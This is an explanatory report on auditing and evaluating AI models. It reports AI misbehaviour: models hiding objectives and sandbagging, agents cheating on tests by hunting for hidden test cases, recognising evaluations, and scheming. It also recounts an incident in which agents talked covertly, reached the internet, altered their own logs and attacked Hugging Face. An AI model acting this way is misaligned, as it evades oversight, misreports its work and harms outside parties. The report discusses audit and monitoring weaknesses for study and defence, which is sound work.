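Queries revealed some information about the reward-model biases in Marks and colleagues' model. The biases came up in 11.4% of samples when auditors had the model continue a third-person description of an assistant's strange behaviour, and in 1.2% when they had it write the user's side of a conversation. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model from Meta's Llama 3.3 and trained it more effectively to conceal this information. Both techniques almost always failed on the rebuilt model.

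They then looked inside their version with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into simpler components called features. One feature was active both when the model exploited several quite different biases and when it read the documents describing them. This suggests the model had linked the biases internally. But the researchers already knew the objective, and the same feature responded to text about chemistry and technology. They were unsure whether finding the feature would have led an auditor to the objective.

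### Trading access for data

Goyal and colleagues published the most systematic comparison in November 2026. They varied three resources together: access to the model, the number of queries or examples, and the computing capacity of the auditor's method. They used probes instead of human auditors. Probes are small neural networks that learn to perform an audit from examples with known answers.

The probes with the least access used only the audited model's answers. Probes with gray-box access also used the numerical scores or word probabilities behind those answers. The researchers then added activations from the hidden layers, which lie between a neural network's input and output. They started with the layer nearest the output. At each step they kept the existing probe fixed and trained an additional part to use the new information. They ran every combination of resources 64 times, varying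 the data and the random settings.

**Measuring a gap between groups.** Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 simple yes-or-no classifiers, some much less fair than others. A probe used 4 to 100 queries and a classifier's responses to estimate how much more often the classifier answered yes for one group than for the other. Deeper access reduced the average error by 1 to 3 percentage points, while more queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points if the probe was large enough to use them.

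The gap is a difference between two averages of the answers, so the auditor can estimate it from the answers alone. The main obstacle is chance variation in a small sample. If both groups have selection rates near 50%, an auditor who simply counts 50 answers from each group estimates the gap with a standard error of 10 percentage points. Reading hidden layers doesn't make the sample larger. This result supports O'Neil's position for the kind of audit she has in mind.

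Next, Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who sometimes falsifies an answer by reporting the model's response to a different input. To make the substitutes hard to spot, they chose similar inputs to which the classifier gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence. They then used a probe to judge whether each reported response was genuine.

They scored the probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine one. Suppose two false answers get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three genuine ones get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The false answer has the higher score in five of the six possible false-genuine pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

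With only yes-or-no answers, the probes scored about 0.50 however many queries they had, because a "no" from an unfamiliar classifier looks the same whichever input produced it. Averaged over all amounts of data and probe sizes, the score behind the answer added 0.08 and the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added another 0.05, probably because it still held input details that later layers had discarded. The total is only about 0.7, partly because the average includes probes that had seen a single query per model and learned almost nothing.

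The experiment assumes that the developer provides the real activations for the substituted input. A developer could falsify those too, although inventing activations that are consistent across several layers is harder than changing a yes to a no. If the product has a public version, comparing its answers with the reported ones is a simpler check.

For the last task, detecting lies, Goyal and colleagues used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether simple statements were true, sometimes after being told to deceive. A wrong answer given under that instruction counted as a lie, because the dataset included only statements the model judged correctly without it. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction.

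On average, probes trained on 100 transcripts with access to one hidden layer had an AUROC of 0.92. Probes trained on 3,000 transcripts without access to hidden layers scored 0.90, but they still used word probabilities, which many outsiders can't see. With only the text of the reply, probes trained on 3,000 transcripts scored 0.86.

| Model | 3,000 transcripts, text only | 3,000 transcripts, text and probabilities | 100 transcripts, with one hidden layer as well |
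|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.849 |
| Gemma | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.930 |
| Llama | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.936 |
| Qwen | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.983 |
| Average | 0.863 | 0.904 | 0.924 |

The hidden layer helped more than extra text alone for all four models. But its advantage over extra transcripts with probabilities depends on Qwen. Without Qwen, the larger sample averages slightly higher, at 0.910 compared with 0.905 for the hidden layer. For some models, a company could therefore make up for withholding activations by providing probabilities and many more transcripts.

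The most accurate probes used both hidden layers and transcripts. A probe with one hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035 on average across the four models.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that most alarms are correct. If 1% of replies are lies, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of honest replies, only about 15% of its alarms will be correct.

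### Why more access sometimes made lie detection worse

Goyal and colleagues then tested the trained probes on three other kinds of lie. In the first, a user stated a harmful purpose and the model denied knowing something it knew. In the second, the model answered a multiple-choice question differently for a user with a harmful purpose than it did in neutral conditions. In the third, the model described its own character as the opposite of what it normally claimed. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie the probes were trained on to 0.67 on the new kinds.

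The multiple-choice lies show how extra access can hurt:

| Access | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.411 | 0.455 | 0.530 |
| Text and probabilities | 0.570 | 0.558 | 0.762 |
| All of the hidden layers tested as well | 0.492 | 0.471 | 0.743 |

Adding probabilities raised the probes for Llama and Mistral slightly above the level of guessing, but adding hidden layers brought them back to about that level. The small fall for Qwen was not statistically significant. Full access still scored higher than text alone in all eight comparisons that Goyal and colleagues report, though the difference for Mistral in this table was tiny.

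The likely reason is overfitting, which means learning details of the training examples that don't hold elsewhere. The probe received eight numbers summarising the word probabilities, such as the model's average confidence, and these can be informative about many kinds of lie. It received 256 numbers from each hidden layer, which gave it far more chances to learn something peculiar to the lies it was trained on.

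The instruction to deceive may be one such peculiarity. It was not part of the probe's input, but it was in the model's input when the researchers computed the hidden layers, so the layers could carry traces of it. A probe that learned to recognise those traces would do very well in the original test without having learned to recognise lying, and would fail where nobody had told the model to lie. The results fit this explanation, since Llama's score fell least on the lies about its own character, where the model had sometimes received such an instruction too. Extra training examples also tended to lower the hidden-layer probes' scores on new kinds of lie, by 0.015 to 0.028 on average.

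Goyal and colleagues did not prove that this caused the drop, but the drop matters for any audit that relies on internal lie detection. An auditor will rarely have labelled examples of the lies a new model might tell, so a detector's score on familiar lies could give false confidence.

### When black-box tools did better

*AuditBench* is a set of 56 models for comparing auditing tools. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3, including flattery, a bias against AI regulation and a tendency to invent citations. They planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess, producing one model for each combination.

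An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, made 16 attempts to identify each model's planted behaviour with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt, and the attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second AI model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| The model's guesses at what a user would write, with the same help | 53.2% |
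| Replies that the auditor begins and the model finishes, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three techniques without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| A white-box tool that alters activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools uses weights or activations, but white-box tools did help on some models. Where the researchers had planted the behaviour with documents and used the weaker method of preventing confessions, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Against the stronger method, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

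The best "black-box" tools need more access than an ordinary chat window gives, so this result only partly supports outside-only audits. To use these tools, an auditor must be able to send raw text without the usual conversation format, write the start of the model's reply, or have the model write the user's next message. Many public products don't allow all of this. An outsider limited to chat would have the same kind of access as the investigator that succeeded 35.5% of the time.

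The way the researchers planted the behaviours also affected which tools did well. Text completion with a second model succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of attempts on the two groups of models trained on documents, perhaps because those models had learned about their behaviour from plain text. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on models trained on conversations. On the hardest group, which combined conversation training with the stronger method of preventing confessions, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group most resembles a frontier model with an unplanted fault.

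Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, also found that black-box techniques did best in most of their tests, although white-box tools generally did better than simple questioning. Their first draft overstated how well white-box tools worked on one model, because they had trained it on too little unrelated material, which made its secret unusually visible in its activations. They corrected this in a later version.

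Sheshadri and colleagues' results also reflect the investigator's skill. It never used the plain text-completion tool in two thirds of the attempts where it had access to it. The honesty tool often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on those false leads. In other cases a white-box tool provided a useful clue. On one group of models, the investigator found the bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 of 16 with either of two improved black-box tools. A more capable investigator might make better use of white-box tools, so the ranking could change as AI agents improve.

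### Models that hide what they can do

A harder problem for evaluators is sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that the UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran on this problem. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a secret password. The other three had odd habits, such as using double negatives, but did not underperform. A second team had to work out which models were hiding their abilities.

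In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours. They could read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes on the activations, but could not train the models. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and accusing all three innocent ones. They had relied too heavily on answers and prompts. The first team had trained the sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model, so their poor answers looked like honest mistakes. The odd habits also made innocent models look suspicious. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model on many tests, but double negatives set off false alarms.

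In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training a sandbagging model on a single correctly answered example from a test restored its full performance on that test. This exposed the sandbagging model that the auditors had missed. But the same training sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The auditors ended up classifying two of the five models correctly, the same score they would have got by labeling every model as sandbagging.

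Training was therefore better for measuring what a model could do than for deciding whether it had been sandbagging. An evaluator who only wants to know whether a model is dangerous may not need to detect sandbagging, but does need the right to fine-tune the model and a correct answer to at least one of the test questions. Training the model on other tests, or training it not to refuse requests, did not work reliably.

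Taylor and colleagues caution against estimating error rates from one team of auditors and so few models. The contest may have been harder than a real audit because the first team deliberately built its models to defeat the auditors. It may have been easier in another way, since fine-tuning might restore abilities locked behind a password more readily than abilities that a model hides in pursuit of its own goals.

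## What have outside tests of frontier models caught and missed?

Outside testers have caught frontier models cheating on tasks, behaving deceptively and favouring some job applicants over others. They missed the most serious known incident, in which hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents attacked another company's systems in July 2026. The attack began inside OpenAI, and the company never meant to release the model mainly responsible.

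### How a frontier model differs from a hiring score

An auditor with the records of a pymetrics model could count how many applicants scored above the cutoff. A frontier model accepts any text and may respond with advice, a computer program or a refusal, so its auditor first has to decide which inputs to try and which responses are failures.

Frontier models also work as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps by running commands, reading files and using websites. Even a small risk at each step can add up. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of breaking a rule at each step, regardless of what happened before. The chance that it breaks a rule at least once in n steps is

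1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

If an agent has a 0.1% chance of acting unsafely at each step, the chance that it does so at least once is about 1% in a task of 10 steps and 86% in one of 2,000. An auditor who tried only short tasks would greatly underestimate the risk on long ones. The actual risk can be even higher, because some agents take greater risks the longer they are stuck.

Test results also go out of date quickly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the commercial tester Gray Swan, lists reports on new models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind dated one day apart in November 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests further testing when a developer adds a tool such as web search, and when outside research gives users new ways to draw out a model's abilities. A model may therefore need a new test even if its developer hasn't changed it.

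A frontier model can do damage before its release, because its developer runs it on the company's own computers for training, testing and research. This makes it different from a hiring score, which can't hurt an applicant until an employer uses it.

### Hiring bias that simple tests missed

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that the result of a paired résumé test on a language model depends heavily on the rest of the prompt.

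The researchers asked commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, and four open-weight models whether to interview each candidate. They based the résumés on 111 real ones from information technology and varied the names to suggest race and gender. Every prompt also contained one of four instructions not to discriminate. In simple prompts like those of earlier studies, the instructions kept the gap between Black and white candidates close to zero.

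The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, three commercial models favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points. The gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open-weight model, rose from 2 points to 11. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The models favoured women too, usually by less.

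The gap stayed about the same when Karvonen and Marks deleted the phrases praising diversity from the text of Meta's careers page, so those phrases don't seem to explain it. The gap's direction fits the audit by Gao and colleagues, in which most of the newer models favoured Black names, though by smaller margins.

The models' written reasoning did not reveal that demographic signals affected their decisions. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. An auditor could find the gap by comparing decisions from ordinary queries, but would have missed it by relying on the explanations.

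Karvonen and Marks needed white-box access to remove the gap. In the open-weight models, they located a direction in the activations along which the two groups differed, then moved every candidate to the midpoint:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v is the list of activations, u is the direction, v · u is the candidate's position along it, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the averages are 3 and 1, b is 2. A candidate at 2.8 moves to 2, as does every other candidate, so the model can no longer use that direction to tell the groups apart. After this change, the gap was always below 2.5 points and typically below 1. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

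When the researchers removed the names and instead gave candidates an alumni group at a historically Black or a mainly white university, the models still favoured candidates linked to the historically Black universities. Neutralising the race direction, which the researchers had derived from unrelated data, greatly reduced the gap. This suggests that the models were inferring race from the university rather than just responding to its prestige.

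The study shows that a clean result in a simple test is unreliable, but it doesn't measure bias in actual hiring. The prompts generally lacked a detailed job description, and the experiment didn't include any employer's real screening system.

### Cheating and broken safeguards

Outside evaluators have also found problems that have no equivalent in a hiring score. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) found cheating in at least 16% of the agent runs that passed automatic scoring on tasks that take eight hours or more. For example, some agents searched for hidden test cases. An evaluator who looked only at the scores would miss the cheating and overestimate what the agents could do.

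METR judged about 25 of 44 incidents of misbehaviour to be deceptive, including five in which the agent's actions could fool a user even on closer review. This share doesn't show how often models deceive people in ordinary use, because all 44 incidents were cases of misbehaviour. METR documented incidents at all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

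Gray Swan tests released models on questions it keeps private, so developers can't train on them. It measures how often a single attempt to get past a model's safeguards succeeds. Attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. In a separate test of agents on ordinary tasks, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios.

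These rates describe one attempt, and an attacker can make many. If each attempt had an independent 5.7% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts. At 1.4%, reaching the same chance would take about 50 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because some methods fail every time and others keep working, so this is only a rough guide. Still, the lower rate is better evidence of resistance to casual misuse than of resistance to a persistent attacker.

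Good scores on several safety benchmarks also aren't always independent evidence that a model is safe, because the benchmarks can measure the same traits. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), published by the UK AI Security Institute, analysed how 192 language models performed on eight safety benchmarks. Three traits explained most of the variation between models: how strictly they refuse requests, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context.

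Item response theory comes from educational testing. A common version gives the chance that a model answers a question safely as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's level on a trait, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates models above that difficulty from those below it. Suppose a is 2 and the model's level is 1. It answers a question of difficulty −1 safely 98% of the time, so asking that question reveals little. It answers one of difficulty 1 safely half the time, and its answer is much more informative.

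Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could estimate the score on several of the benchmarks from about ten questions by choosing informative questions as they went along. This cut the cost of testing by 97–99%. They also showed that the method can detect when a company has changed the model behind an API, so it could help an outsider check whether the public still gets the model that an evaluator tested.

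### When a model recognises the test

A frontier model may learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect an emissions test. Apollo Research (2026) defines evaluation awareness as the ability to tell testing from real use and adapt, for instance by behaving more safely during the test.

A small calculation shows how much this can weaken a clean result. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model would misbehave in real use. Their test catches such a model 80% of the time and never accuses a well-behaved one. After a clean result, the chance that the model would misbehave is

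(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2%

Now suppose a misbehaving model recognises the test 90% of the time and behaves well when it does. It passes with a probability of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 92%, so a clean result lowers the chance of misbehaviour only from 10% to about 9%. More tests of the same kind won't help much if the model recognises those too.

The problem has grown with newer models. Hobbhahn (2025), the head of Apollo Research, reported in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that the rate of evaluation awareness was 1–2% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Some models looked for files with names like "grader.py" during a test. Removing evaluation awareness made covert harmful behaviour more common, and adding it made it rarer.

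In 2025, Apollo partnered with OpenAI to test a training method meant to reduce scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Longterm Wiki's *Apollo Research* reports that the method cut detected scheming from 13% to 0.4%. But it also quotes Apollo's summary, which calls the results "complicated by models' increasing ability to recognize our evaluation environments". The lower rate might mean that the training reduced scheming, or that the trained model was better at recognizing the tests.

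Better recognition of tests is unlikely to explain the whole fall in scheming. Suppose the training changed only how often the model recognised a test, and the model never schemed when it recognised one. It would have to recognise at least 97% of the tests to bring the rate from 13% down to 0.4%, far more than the 20.6% Hobbhahn gives, although researchers can count only the recognition they detect. Apollo's caution is therefore justified, and so is its conclusion that the method reduced scheming without eliminating it.

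OpenAI's cooperation mattered here because an ordinary customer can't compare a model before and after a particular kind of training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) summarises further joint work, which found that models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what users ask for as reinforcement learning progresses. A test of the finished model might catch this preference but couldn't show how it developed.

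Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory with less access, measured a related effect by giving frontier models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the models answered more cautiously and reasoned for longer when the person seemed to work at an AI company. The differences were small on average. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones did not.

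Evaluators who want to know why a model behaved well often depend on its written reasoning, which may become less useful. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that competition could push developers towards models whose reasoning people can't read at all. It also warns of sandbagging.

Chen, Ghersengorin and Conitzer (2025) argue that evaluators should use game theory to examine what a test can prove if the model understands its situation and reasons strategically. Doing so would at least make evaluators state their assumption that the model can't tell a test from real use, though it wouldn't establish whether the assumption was true.

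Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling real use does not let auditors anticipate new problems. Samples of real use include the model's ordinary behaviour but few examples of rare dangers. Evaluators can create those dangers in a test, but the model may then detect that it is being tested.

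### The Hugging Face incident

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring several models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem to May, when an agent in a training run left a note for others in a shared store of software packages. Agents later used the store to exchange discoveries and reach the internet. Their activity caused the store to fail on July 4, and OpenAI erased the messages when it rebuilt the store. By July 8, agents had created a new message board there.

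METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used this board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. The agents ran their own commands on the company's servers, and OpenAI reports that they obtained limited private data and many credentials.

Impossible tasks played an important part in the incident. The benchmark, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to generate the flags, but believed the scoring system would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version didn't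 check how flags were obtained, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned task. Yet more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined it. METR attributes this to the agents' belief that the group's research would be useful and to their general inclination to help peers.

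OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, more than two months after the first note in May. Its staff linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and the company disclosed its involvement on July 21. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion on July 16.

### Could a test before release have caught it?

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a final-checkpoint test, which examines the finished model shortly before public release, could not have caught the incident because the problem arose much earlier in development. This is clearly true of the model mainly responsible. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so there would have been no final checkpoint to test.

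The other 5% or so were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. An outside evaluator could have tested that model before its release, but probably under very different conditions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the agents ran without the cybersecurity safeguards, standing instructions and automatic review used in its products. They also shared infrastructure with many other agents. METR found that the group reached several milestones that its members could not have reached alone, so an evaluator who tested the right model, but only one agent at a time, might still have missed the danger.

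But outsiders had already found part of the problem. In May, two months before the attack, METR warned in its report on cheating and deception that agents would go to great lengths to pass hard tasks, though it did not predict this incident. To see how that tendency might lead to an attack, someone also had to know that OpenAI was running large numbers of agents on tasks it had never seen solved, and that the agents could communicate through a shared system. Only people with access to OpenAI's internal records could have known all of this.

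Apollo gives two other reasons why final-checkpoint tests are not enough. One is evaluation awareness, and the other is that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model. The incident supports the second. By OpenAI's account, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the security response in early July did not know how significant this was. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, count this among several missed chances to spot the activity.

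Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two employees had told executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to the newspaper, the executives replied that testing had to move quickly and added no further security measures. An outside evaluator with the same information might have had no more influence than the employees did.

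Better access would not have guaranteed that anyone understood the signs in time. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that unauthorised communication between agents and attempts to probe its systems had both become more common as training went on. But it found this only after the attack, using monitoring tools it had improved because it now knew what to look for. Apollo Research also concedes that developers understand their own training runs far better than outsiders realistically can. Still, an embedded evaluator would have had a chance to notice the trend, unlike a tester of released models.

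### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI let outside researchers examine the incident while it was still investigating it. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between July 29 and August 16. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

The two sides agreed on seven questions in advance. Most were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate.

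The second and third visits changed the evidence considerably. At first the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of an intrusion. That would be a poor sample for estimating how many agents on the board joined the attack, since it favoured those that did. For the last visit, OpenAI searched for any use of the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set.

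The investigators also tested whether the larger set was complete by picking 100 messages at random from the board and trying to find the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This check was stronger than the one Meta's reviewer made of the company's advertising counts, because the investigators could compare two sources of records, although both came from OpenAI.

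The investigators could not query the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could read what the agents had done but could not recreate the situation with one thing changed. With access, for example, they could have tested whether impossible tasks caused the misbehaviour by giving the same model only solvable tasks and checking whether it still looked for other agents. The records make that explanation plausible, but an experiment could have measured how much difference the tasks made.

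The records were not entirely trustworthy because the agents, unlike a hiring tool, could alter the logs of their own actions. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents had made it appear that they ran one command when they had run another. All the alterations METR found were small and obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

Most transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so the investigators had AI agents do much of the analysis. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, even though copies of it had joined the attack. METR reports that the model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but doubted they would have noticed if it had. They checked samples by hand, which gives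 more confidence in the main sequence of events than in the details of how agents reasoned.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's published report, and limited the report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. It also admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its drafting and editing decisions. METR stands by its findings and calls the exercise an excellent precedent, while Jackson and Ford call the exercise's limits "terrifying".

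Both judgements are reasonable because they concern different things. The investigation gave the public a detailed outside account of what the agents did, which querying a released model could not have produced. It provides much less evidence about whether something similar will happen again, because the investigators could not examine the model's training or assess the repairs.

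## On what terms do frontier companies admit outside evaluators?

Frontier AI companies admit outside evaluators by private agreement, so each company decides whom to let in, what they see and, to some extent, what they publish. Until 2026, most evaluators got brief access to a nearly finished model. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that some evaluators would work inside their companies. Anthropic's terms give these evaluators nearly the same access as its own risk staff, while OpenAI's terms are narrower. Both companies can have confidential material removed from the published reports.

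### Access before autumn 2026

Outside evaluators were usually allowed to query a model for a limited time before its release. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints (versions saved during training) as well as the final release candidates. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, criticised OpenAI in *OpenAI's Latest Threats Make a Mockery of Its Claims to Openness* and reported that the two outside evaluators of an earlier model, o1, could give no firm assurances about its safety, partly because they had too little time and access.

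OpenAI described its terms for outside evaluators in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Depending on the test, evaluators could query versions of a model with fewer safeguards, read the model's written reasoning, or submit queries without OpenAI keeping a copy. The company offered to pay all of them, whatever they found, and some declined payment.

Evaluators signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved what they published. Contract excerpts that OpenAI released show that the terms of the agreement were themselves confidential, so an evaluator needed OpenAI's consent to tell readers about the limits on its work. The excerpts also show that results from any version of a model still unreleased on the planned publication date were confidential, so a fault in an early checkpoint could stay secret even after the public had the finished model.

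This arrangement was already changing in early 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed companies rather than single models, and METR planned to repeat the exercise periodically instead of waiting for model releases.

### The September pledges

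Company leaders promised much more in September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face incident became public. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for companies to pace the development of frontier AI, with embedded evaluators as a first step. On September 12, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged "employee-like access" for independent evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) cites similar calls by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

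Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This promise is much weaker than Altman's, since a company could keep it without giving any evaluator the same access as an employee. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that OpenAI presented its new programme as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He thinks the programme plausibly fulfils the Accord, but not the pledge.

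### What the agreements allow

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI followed on November 16 with four pilots, listed in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Three of its partners, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, are established evaluators, and the fourth, Goodfire, specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any of the four agreements.

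| Arrangement | Time and staff | What the evaluators can see | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six people, from October | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk teams use them, and conversations with staff | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in set categories. METR can say whether it thinks they are justified. |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Six people for four months | For the first stage, selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems, and some staff | Two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions. |
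| OpenAI and METR | Two planned assessments | For the first, checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information. |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks from early December, unpaid | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with their raw reasoning; selected internal tests, past transcripts and safety documents | Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions. Transluce can report refused access but can't publish results on internal-only models. |
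| OpenAI and Goodfire | A team of interpretability researchers | Model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Goodfire will also publish some. |

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to that of resident examiners inside large banks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The comparison fits the daily work better than the legal position, because bank examiners work for a regulator and a bank cannot send them home, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Anthropic also decides whether a passage falls into one of the categories it can redact. These include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*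 (Сизов, 2026).

OpenAI keeps more control over which evaluators it admits and how they use what employees tell them. Transluce can send only staff whom OpenAI approves, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

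The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident were copies of such a model. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another internal-only model, it could not tell the public. It would report the finding to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the unredacted version of its report. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redaction to that committee.

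The public payment terms also vary. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, which covers only its computing costs, equipment and workspace. Goodfire looks more like a supplier than an auditor, since its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz makes the same point and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which counts in favour of its independence.

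### What redaction left of the first report

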